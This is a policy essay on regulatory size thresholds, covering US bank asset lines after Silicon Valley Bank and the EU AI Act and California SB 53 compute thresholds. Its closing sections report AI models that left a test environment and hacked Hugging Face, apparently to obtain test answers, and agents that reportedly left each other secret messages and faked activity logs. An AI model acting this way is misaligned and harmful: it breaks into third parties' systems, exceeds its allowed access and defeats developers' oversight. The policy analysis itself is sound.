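When the bank crossed $100 billion in assets, it got a new team of about 20 examiners, up from eight. In November 2021, their first detailed review of its liquidity found the problem and led to six formal findings, all about basic weaknesses.

Supervisors took much longer to act. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review, the old team had rated the bank's liquidity "Strong" in May 2021, and the new team was reluctant to contradict a recent good rating and did not downgrade the bank until August 2022. Supervisors then spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required the bank to fix its problems, but the bank failed before they delivered the agreement. By then the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had.

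The bank's managers responded to some warnings by changing how they measured risk. The bank had exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, and in April 2022 it got back within them by assuming that depositors would keep their money there for longer. It also repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests from July 2022, and managers switched to less cautious assumptions.

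One indicator that supervisors commonly used for banks under $100 billion was the share of funding from "core" deposits, which excluded large fixed-term deposits and deposits placed through brokers. This measure made Silicon Valley Bank look more stable than it was, because its huge uninsured accounts counted as core.

### Did the line fail, or the supervision?

The Fed's review blamed the bank's managers first, then the supervisors, and also the looser rules of 2019 and a shift towards less assertive supervision. Michael Barr, then the Fed's head of supervision, ordered the review. Staff wrote it in less than seven weeks and with the benefit of hindsight, as the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges.

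Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, commissioned a second review from the consultants Starling and presented its first findings in September 2026. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that the review found supervisors knew or should have known about the weaknesses by March 2022, and that examiners felt safer doing nothing than risking a mistake. The review also concluded that the looser rules did not cause the delays. Senator Elizabeth Warren called it an "embarrassing attempt to rewrite history" to prepare for more deregulation. The Fed did not release the full report with the findings. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the preliminary version as an assessment of three earlier government reviews, so it adds little new evidence so far.

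The best evidence against the higher line comes from the liquidity coverage ratio, which requires a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals in a crisis. The Federal Reserve estimates that Silicon Valley Bank would have failed the full version in every month from March 2022 to February 2023, when it was about $14 billion short.

But the old rules would have applied the full version only because the bank had more than $10 billion of foreign business, a separate threshold from asset size. Bankregblog's *The Biden Administration's Fact Sheet on the Regulation of Large Regional Banks* explains that other banks with more than $50 billion in assets had to meet a version that was effectively 70 percent as strict. The Fed calculated a similar reduced test for the same months, and Silicon Valley Bank would have passed it. The Fed accepts that the bank might have kept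 its foreign business below $10 billion to avoid the stricter rules, as the research on bunching would suggest.

Even the full ratio would not have stopped the run, because an extra $14 billion would have helped little when customers were trying to withdraw about $140 billion in two days. But a shortfall published a year earlier could have made the bank act sooner, or made some customers leave while the bank could still sell assets in an orderly way.

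The capital rules would probably have made less difference. Counting the losses on securities available for sale would have reduced the bank's main capital ratio from 12.1 to 10.4 percent at the end of 2022, still well above the 7 percent it needed to pay dividends freely. Earlier stress tests could have helped, but only if they had included a sharp rise in interest rates.

The bank's trouble was visible without the missing tests. The economist Paul Kupiec told the Senate that the bank's ordinary quarterly reports showed it was probably insolvent once its assets were valued at market prices (Kupiec, 2023). He concluded that the 2018 law had nothing to do with the failure. The Fed's inspector general also faulted supervisors for not adjusting their approach as the bank grew and for not examining its interest-rate risk closely enough, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Watchdog report finds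 flaws in Fed’s supervision of SVB* (2023).

Supervision is therefore the better explanation, but Kupiec overstates the case. Before 2021, the Fed gave the bank only limited liquidity reviews because its guidelines for smaller banks called for no more. According to the Fed's review, supervisors also did not want to appear to apply large-bank standards early, given what policymakers had told them. A lower asset-size line could have brought in the larger team sooner, and that team found serious problems within months. It might still have been slow to act, but it would have had more time.

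The failure also suggests that $250 billion was too high as a measure of impact. With $212 billion in assets, the bank was large enough that the government protected deposits above the normal insurance limit when it failed. The International Center for Law and Economics says the bank was well short of the asset-size lines, but this is true only of the $250 billion line.

### Better lines

One proposed remedy is to replace a single line with graduated bands. Suppose a bank earns 1 percent on its assets and crossing a line costs $20 million a year. The bank has to grow $2 billion past the line before the extra profit covers that cost. If regulators split the same duties into four steps that each cost $5 million a year, the bank needs to grow only $500 million to cover each one. It then has less reason to stop growing at any one step, but it faces four steps instead of one. The 2019 categories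 moved in this direction, and the new bunching below $100 billion and $250 billion shows that steps still affect behaviour.

Another remedy is to index the lines, so that they rise automatically with prices or the size of the economy. Without indexing, a line gradually comes to cover firms it was never meant for. The cap on debit-card fees applied to about 80 banks when Congress passed it and now applies to roughly 130. An extreme case is the rule that banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. That figure has not changed since 1972 and would be more than $75,000 today if it had kept up with inflation. The International Center for Law and Economics argues that the resulting large number of reports can hide real money laundering.

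Neither remedy helps with a risky bank that is small. To cover such a bank, a regulator needs the power to apply the stricter rules to individual banks below the line, much as the EU can designate AI models below its compute threshold. The Silicon Valley Bank case suggests that relying too much on this power is risky, since supervisors who were slow to downgrade a bank above the line might well be slower to make an exception for one below it.

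### The push to raise the lines

American regulators are now trying to move most of these lines up:

| Agency | What begins at the line | Existing line | New line |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC | Stricter standards for managing risk | $50 billion | $700 billion |
| FDIC | Large-bank method for setting insurance premiums | $10 billion | $30 billion |
| FDIC | Plans for dealing with the bank's failure | $50 billion | $100 billion |
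| Federal Reserve | Some of its rules for large banks | $100 billion | About $150 billion |
| Federal Reserve | Some of its strictest rules | $700 billion | Nearly $1 trillion |

In December 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed raising the asset threshold for its stricter standards. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the number of banks under those standards would fall from 38 to eight, but the OCC could still apply them to a smaller bank that was very complex or unusually risky. Critics quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OCC’s Bank Threshold Change Puts System at Risk, Critics Warn* (2026) called the proposal an overreaction. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, its assets were less than a third of the proposed threshold.

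The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) followed in June 2026. Its change to insurance premiums would reclassify 76 large banks as small ones and adjust the line for inflation every four years, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026). The FDIC also has a proposal on planning for bank failures (Orrick, 2026).

The Fed's figures are less firm, because they come from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters in September. Bowman had suggested in January that the lines should follow nominal GDP, which includes both growth and inflation (Banking Dive quotes her calling this "a simple solution"). Applied from 2019, that would raise the lines by 37 percent, taking the $700 billion line to about $960 billion and the $100 billion line to $137 billion. The reported figure for the lower line is $150 billion, which seems to have been rounded up generously. Silicon Valley Bank would still have crossed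 a $150 billion line, but later.

Only Congress can change some of the lines, including the one at $250 billion. In September, Senator Katie Britt was preparing a bill to index bank thresholds (Williams, 2026, *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill*). On 1 December, Bowman told Congress that the Fed was still developing its own proposal, which would update the lines it controls every five years (EconoTimes).

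All these proposals assume that banks will keep growing. Banks usually want more assets because more lending means more profit, so a bank that stays below a line gives up business. AI developers, however, want to get the same result with less compute, because compute costs money. A developer can therefore end up below a threshold without giving up anything or even thinking about the law.

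## The EU's 10^25 line for general-purpose models

The American bank rules and the European Union's AI Act both impose extra duties based on size. The AI Act, which dates from June 2024, makes more allowance for cases where size is misleading. A developer whose model is above the line of 10^25 operations can argue that the extra duties shouldn't apply, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can extend them to a model below the line. As written, no other AI threshold is so clearly designed for triage. But as of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of anyone using either route.

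The line applies to general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat training with more than 10^23 operations as an indication that a model is general-purpose, if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech, for example, is not general-purpose. The guidelines don't bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

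### Getting into the class and out of it

Article 51 of the AI Act creates a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Systemic risk here means, roughly, large-scale harm that could spread through the many products built on a model. A model belongs in the class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model meets this test if more than 10^25 operations were used to train it.

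Suppose a company plans to train a model with 1.1 × 10^25 operations. Under Article 52, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the 10^25 line. The Commission expects companies to estimate the total before the main training run starts, because they have to allocate the chips in advance. The notice gives the total to two significant figures and explains how the company worked it out.

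With the notice, the company may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. Since the model may not exist yet, the evidence can include forecasts of its benchmark scores and details such as its size and training data. The Commission also considers how far the total exceeds the line, so this company should have an easier case than one at 9 × 10^25.

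The company cannot win an exemption by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe. In the Commission's view, the model still poses a systemic risk, which the safeguards help manage. This rule is sensible because safeguards can fail or be removed, but it means that exemptions are mainly for models less capable than the leading ones, rather than for powerful models that a company manages well.

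The extra duties continue while the Commission decides. If it accepts the company's arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the company, which must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If it intends to reject the arguments, it must first show the company a draft decision and hear its reply.

The standard for "most advanced" rises as models improve, so a model could meet it in January and be well behind by December. But Article 52 provides for these arguments only when a company notifies the Commission. It gives a right to reassessment, after six months and with new reasons, only to companies whose models the Commission itself designated. If a model entered the class because of its compute, its company has no express way to have it removed once rivals overtake it.

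The Commission can designate a model below the line as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The first four, which the legal site Springlex reproduces in *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute (or its cost, duration or energy use), and the kinds of input and output. Most of these also measure size, so to designate a small model with dangerous abilities, the Commission would have to rely mainly on the annex's other criteria, such as benchmark results and how widely people use the model.

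The Commission can also change the number through a delegated act, a form of secondary law. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for reasons such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

### What goes into the total

Under the guidelines, a company has to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes the operations used to generate any non-public synthetic data (training material produced by another model), even for output the company threw away.

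The model trained by the company above crosses the line only because the synthetic tokens it discarded also count. The model has 50 billion active parameters and trains on 24 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10^24 operations by the 6ND rule. One trillion of those tokens are synthetic. A model with 200 billion active parameters generated 10 trillion tokens, and the company kept the best tenth. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the synthetic data took 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 4 × 10^24, operations. The total is 1.12 × 10^25. If only the tokens the company kept counted, the total would be 7.6 × 10^24, which is below the line.

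Compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data does not count toward the threshold, because developers may be unable to tell such data from other text on the internet. The company could get back below the threshold by publishing all 10 trillion tokens, but this would give its competitors valuable data.

Companies may also leave out compute for safety tests, for failed experiments that contributed only to their staff's knowledge, and for auxiliary models, such as those that grade a model's answers during training. All counted operations have equal weight, whatever their numerical precision.

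These choices are reasonable, but several could reasonably have been different. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests counting everything that directly changes the deployed model by default, with specific exclusions. It says that much of its guidance draws on limited data and informal conversations with staff because AI companies publish so little about how they train models.

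### When somebody else modifies the model

Many companies adapt a model that another company trained. The Act calls the company responsible for a model its provider, and the guidelines suggest that the adapter becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the modification would have to use more than 10^25. If the adapter can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant line instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

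Anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model beyond this threshold must notify the Commission and take on all the extra duties for such models. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently this large and calls the rule mainly forward-looking.

I doubt that a third of the original model's training compute is a good guide to which modifications matter. The refinements that Heim and Koessler described usually took far less than that, yet could still improve a model a great deal. A company could make an existing model much better at breaking into computers without coming near the threshold. The Commission chose a relative rule because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. That is true, and it explains why the rule uses a fraction, but it doesn't explain why the fraction is so large.

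### What the extra duties require

| Duty | General-purpose model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for the AI Office | Yes, unless open-source | Yes |
| Give information to companies building on the model | Yes, unless open-source | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of training data | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model | No | Yes |
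| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its hardware against attack | No | Yes |

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these models. Providers can show that they comply by following an approved code of practice or by another method, which they must explain to the Office.

None of these duties forbids anyone to train or sell a model of any size. The duty to reduce systemic risks comes closest to a restriction, because in an extreme case it could mean holding a model back. But what it requires depends on the risks the provider finds, not on the number of operations.

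The Commission can also demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce risks or recall the model. It can fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Exceeding 10^25 operations is not a ground for recalling a model. The line has no equivalent of the minimum ratio in the capital rules, which a firm must stay above to keep doing business.

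The provider does most of the closer examination, by evaluating its own model and assessing the risks. This saves the Office much work, but it has the same weakness as the HBOS stress test, because the supervisor accepts results from the firm it supervises. How well the Act works as triage therefore depends on how often the Office runs its own tests.

### The case for starting with compute

Heim and Koessler list six useful properties of training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo and co-authors, also lists six, and the two lists largely overlap.

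Training compute is only a rough guide to capability, because abilities do not rise as smoothly with compute as prediction errors fall. Pistillo and co-authors mention that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when scores jumped. Critics reply that such jumps come from marking answers only right or wrong, and that partial credit would show steady progress. Even so, the jumps can matter in practice, because a nearly correct sum is still wrong. They also make it impossible to set a compute threshold exactly where a dangerous ability begins, which is a good reason to use the threshold only to decide which models to test.

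Training compute is easy to measure. The total still depends on some judgement, as the rules on synthetic data show, but much less than the result of a capability test does.

Developers can estimate a model's training compute before they train it. Capability tests are a better guide to danger, but nobody can run them until the model exists, and user numbers aren't available until its release. This timing is probably the best argument for the EU's line, because it gives the AI Office a chance to talk to a developer before the model exists.

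**The threshold is hard to avoid.** Heim and Koessler regard better algorithms as gradual progress rather than evasion. Either way, the AI Office has the same problem, because a more capable model can fall below the line.

**Outsiders can check a model's training compute.** Erben and colleagues suggest using the records of firms that rent out chips, and comparing estimates based on hardware with estimates based on the model's design. They treat undeclared training runs as a separate problem, for which they discuss protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

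The European Commission explained in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that the 10^25 line was meant to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were making at the time. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford to train models that cross it.

Heim and Koessler draw two main uses for a threshold from this list. It should give regulators a view of possible large-scale risks and make companies spend enough on understanding them. They would base the final choice of safeguards mainly on later tests, and they found the Act mostly consistent with this advice.

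Sara Hooker's 2024 critique questioned whether compute tracks risk at all and warned that thresholds could soon be obsolete. They largely reply that she misjudged what the thresholds were for. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the obvious alternative, testing every new model for dangerous abilities, would cost start-ups a lot and mostly find nothing. I think this answers the objection that compute is an imprecise measure of risk, since a filter can be imprecise, but not the objection that it is becoming less precise.

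Heim has become more cautious on that point. In a study a year later, he, Erben and others wrote that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened. Developers now get better results by letting a finished model reason for longer on each question, which adds nothing to its training compute. They also rely more on synthetic data and on methods in which a model learns from its own attempts. Heim and his co-authors say their recommendations would probably have been different if they had written a year earlier.

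### How many models the line catches

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed various compute thresholds by the end of 2028. They first projected the world's total compute for AI. One source suggested it would grow by a factor of 3.4 each year, and another suggested 6.3. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, for a central estimate of about 4.1 a year.

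They then assumed that 40 percent of this compute would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They divided the training compute among individual models using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90 percent of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest one. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions. The table gives the median number of models above each line and the range that contained 90 percent of the results.

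| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the predicted ranges. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had fitted the method to data from the same years, and no model exceeded 10^25 until 2023. The 2024 result is a slightly better test. The method gave 23 models and Epoch AI had counted 24, although Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest model by hand.

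Epoch AI's own forecast, which uses a different method, partly supports this one. Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, compared with 24 in this forecast. Both forecasts use Epoch AI's database, so they would share any errors in it.

The Act could cover more or fewer models than forecast. The database leaves out less prominent models, and the forecast omits companies that become providers by modifying a model. But the forecast also includes models that nobody offers in the EU and some image and video generators that may not count as general-purpose.

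Erben and colleagues recommend using the line to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The median forecast for the end of 2026 is 77 models, about four to eight times that number. Some of the 77 will be old models that few people still use, but the median forecasts also imply about 32 new models in 2026 and 48 in 2028. If the AI Office could examine 20 models a year (an invented figure), it would cover fewer than half of the new ones in 2028 and would need another way to choose among them.

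One remedy is to raise the line. Judging by the table, the Commission would have to raise it about tenfold every two years to keep the number of models above it roughly constant. About 23 models were above 10^25 at the end of 2024, and the median estimates are 24 above 10^26 at the end of 2026 and 27 above 10^27 at the end of 2028. Alternatively, the rule could cover models within a factor of ten of the largest so far, so that the line moves automatically. Kumar and Manning estimate that such a rule would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, although the range is wide.

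Raising the line would suit the Act's definition, which is about matching the most advanced models, better than it would suit the purpose of preventing harm. If better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold in two years. If the line rose tenfold over the same period, the ratio between it and the compute needed for that ability would grow about 60-fold. A model that can help someone make a weapon remains dangerous after better models appear, unless society's defences have also improved, which Heim and Koessler accept as a reason for raising a threshold.

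Erben and colleagues advise reviewing the compute threshold regularly instead of trying to make it track a fixed level of ability. This keeps the workload manageable, but it relies on the designation power to cover dangerous models below the threshold.

### The position in late 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* but left the 10^25 threshold unchanged. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July still has the figure in Article 51, with no amendment marked, and there is no public sign of a later change.

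The Commission has been able to designate models and rule on companies' arguments since 2 August 2025. Its powers to demand information, run evaluations, order measures and impose fines followed a year later. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office used its new powers quickly. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026 and put additional questions to those with models in the systemic-risk class. Using the class to decide which providers get more scrutiny is how a filter should work. The additional questions also suggest that the Office has a working list of these providers, even if outsiders cannot see it. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers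 and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

A compute threshold can put a company under the AI Office's supervision without ensuring that the Office hears about a problem first. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to the Chinese article *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

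The EU also had to wait three months for access to Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Formal powers to evaluate a model are of limited use if evaluation starts long after the model is in use.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, points out that the Act may apply even to models that are never sold to the public. For instance, the guidelines cover a model that a company uses internally if that use is essential to a product the company supplies to others.

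On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). His threat was a response to what models had done rather than to the amount of compute used to train them. A month later, Euronews called the incidents the first enforcement test of the rules.

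### If nobody uses the exceptions

The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. No list, designation, successful rebuttal or count of notifications seems to be public. Some of this may have happened in private, since Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish notifications or its rulings on companies' arguments.

Companies might have innocent reasons for not contesting the presumption. Until August 2026, the Commission could not fine them for ignoring the duties. The largest developers plainly have some of the most advanced models, so they have no grounds for contesting it. A smaller company just over the line has a better case, but it would have to tell the Commission in writing that its model is not among the most advanced, which is awkward when it is telling customers the opposite. Many companies may also think that evaluating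 a large model and protecting it from theft are worth doing anyway.

Designation is more worrying, because an absence of designations could mean either that no model below the line is dangerous enough or that nobody has looked. The Act does not provide for random checks below the line. The Office can ask for technical documents on most general-purpose models, which gives it more information than the hospital inspectors' scores provided, but providers of open-source models below 10^25 don't have to supply these documents. Anyone can copy and modify such a model once it is published, so the Office has the least information about some of the models that would be hardest to recall.

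A small difference in compute matters a lot for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose pre-training ended just short of the line. If later training took it over, the company has to prove that the model is an exception, and otherwise the Commission has to make the case for including it.

If the exceptions have gone unused, the line is still a filter in the sense that matters most to developers, because crossing it does not stop them from selling a model. But compute alone has then determined which companies have the extra duties, much as asset size does for American banks, so low-risk models above the line have remained subject to those duties and risky models below it have escaped them. Sixteen months is a short time to judge a new procedure, and a single well-reasoned designation would show that the Commission is willing to look below the line.

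It would also take staff. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the Commission was already facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. An understaffed office will naturally start with the models that companies have to report.

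## California's 10^26 line and the 2026 incident it did not cover

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. Unlike the EU's rules, it has no exceptions to the threshold. A developer can't exempt a model above it by arguing that the model is harmless, and officials can't extend the law to a dangerous model below it.

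In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. State officials said that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident. Some accounts attribute this to the compute line, and others to the law's narrow definition of a reportable incident. The definition alone was probably enough to exclude the incident, though the compute line may also have excluded it.

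### Who has to do what

Foundation models learn from broad data and can do many different tasks. Under SB 53, one counts as a "frontier model" if it took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) and other material changes. A model with 8 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would total 1.1 × 10^26 and exceed the threshold.

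A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to, so the duties can begin before the model is finished. Because the developer must itself have used that much compute, or intend to, a company that adapts another developer's model seems to stay outside the law unless its own work takes more than 10^26 operations. In the EU, using a third of the original model's compute is enough to bring the adapting company under the rules.

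SB 53 then adds a revenue test. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. An analysis for legislators, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), gives the duties of each group:

| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
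| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new model | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from using its models internally | No | Yes |

The basic facts include the model's release date, languages and intended uses. The safety framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it would respond to that risk, and how it protects the model from theft. The highest fine is $1 million.

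The revenue test can only reduce a company's duties. A start-up that has spent $600 million on a model but sold very little has only the lighter duties. A company with billions in revenue has none if its largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations.

California uses compute to sort models rather than to limit them, since crossing the line doesn't stop anyone from training or selling a model. Crossing it should lead to a closer look, but SB 53 leaves that mostly up to the company and sets no standard for it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could find a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use and have no duty under the law to reduce it. A large developer does have to follow its own framework, which might require it to act, but the developer writes that framework itself.

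### How the line became fixed

State senator Scott Wiener's first attempt at an AI safety law, SB 1047 (the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act*), used the same figure. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. A state agency was to set the compute figure from 2027, and a new state board would have had the power to update the scope. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. It did not cap compute, and the Assembly committee pointed out that it would prohibit the use of a model only in extreme cases, where there was an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or huge economic damage.

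Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it could miss dangerous models. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

Newsom then asked a group of experts, led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, for a better approach. The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, advised against relying on compute alone and treated it as a first filter, much as Heim and Koessler do.

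With his second bill, SB 53, Wiener tried to put the group's recommendations into law. The bill kept the 10^26 line and combined it only with revenue, which does not indicate what a company's models can do. In July 2025, according to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill still let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation. Amendments in early September, meant to satisfy opponents, removed that power. The Department of Technology must instead recommend changes to the Legislature each year.

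The amendments also excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. For some kinds of incident, they required reporting only if the incident caused harm. Newsom had objected to a law that covered only the largest models, but he signed this one, which used the same compute figure and gave no official the power to change it.

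There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision to legislators. An Attorney General who could rewrite the definition could expand the office's own powers, and companies want to know the rules before they spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. But this route is slow, because the Legislature would have to pass a bill after receiving the department's first recommendations, which are due by 1 January 2027. If that bill followed SB 53's timetable, with a signature in September and a start in January, the new definition would apply from 2028.

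The law also lists factors for the department to consider, including whether developers can tell in advance that the rule will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on all three. The department must make sure that the definitions reflect technological developments, but the list doesn't include how many dangerous models the definitions fail to cover.

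Legislators accepted in the findings at the start of *California SB 53* (2025) that models behind the frontier might one day pose a catastrophic risk, and that addressing that risk might require another law.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the safety filters that normally prevent hacking. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol, already public, and at least one more capable model that was not, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's background paper for an August hearing, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.

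Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. OpenAI made the connection public on 21 July.

Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations. Its policy manager Kyla Guru described them at the hearing on 10 August (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Meta also disclosed an incident. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, told the hearing that the state knew of these incidents because the companies had disclosed them voluntarily.

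### Why OpenAI did not have to report it

Snow said that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53. He did not say which threshold, and no state document seems to give a fuller legal reason.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, gave two reasons the law did not cover the incident. She said the "primary problem" was that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed, and a secondary one was the high level of harm required. KQED attributed the gap to the definition of an incident. The emergency office gave roughly the same explanation when it later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report all their cybersecurity incidents.

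A frontier developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident", normally within 15 days of discovering them. The definitions in the committee's analysis of SB 53 can be compared with what happened in July:

| Kind of incident | Did the break-in fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | No, because the damage was far too small |
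| Developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | Loss of control, but nobody hurt |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The July incident resembles the second kind in everything but scale. The law's list of catastrophic risks includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control, and the incident involved both. But these qualify only if they risk killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

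The last kind requires no injury or damage. According to Mission Local, the research group METR found in an independent report that OpenAI's agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks a lot like deceiving the developer to evade its monitoring.

SB 53's exclusion for safety tests appears only in the definition of this last kind of incident, and it covers tests designed to bring out deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion may well not apply, although KQED reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of test. Even if the exclusion doesn't apply, lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the faked logs showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

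METR's findings came out in late August, after Snow had given the state's answer. The office's remark to Mission Local, published on 9 September, does not address them. The office may have considered this definition in private and rejected it, but the public record doesn't show that it did.

All four definitions apply only to frontier models, so if OpenAI's models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, it had nothing to report, regardless of what the models did. Neither Snow nor the background paper gives a figure for their training compute. Bauer-Kahan's remark is about the models of 2025, and it is doubtful even for those, because Epoch AI had already put Grok-3 above the line. A Brookings article describes the threshold as several orders of magnitude above current models, which is wrong, since Meta's Llama 3, from 2024, was within a factor of three of it.

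The compute line could therefore have excluded the incident, but nobody has shown that it did. The first three definitions would have excluded it anyway, and the state's answer on the fourth is unclear.

Even the people responsible for the law described it inaccurately or incompletely. At the hearing, Bauer-Kahan listed a compute threshold, a spending threshold, 50 deaths or injuries, and $1 billion of damage as conditions for a report. SB 53 has a revenue threshold but no spending threshold, and a single injury is enough for two of its four kinds of incident. The background paper left out the smaller frontier developers and the definition that covers deception, which was the only one that might have applied to the 2026 incident.

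### The state's response

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53. The blogger Goryachev reports that the company cited its own July incident as the reason and argued that public safety should not depend on companies finding such problems themselves.

Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The Department of Technology does review the definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer each year, but the review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so the spokesperson's claim is not true of that definition. The department also stopped accepting public comments for its first review on 1 June, more than five weeks before the break-in.

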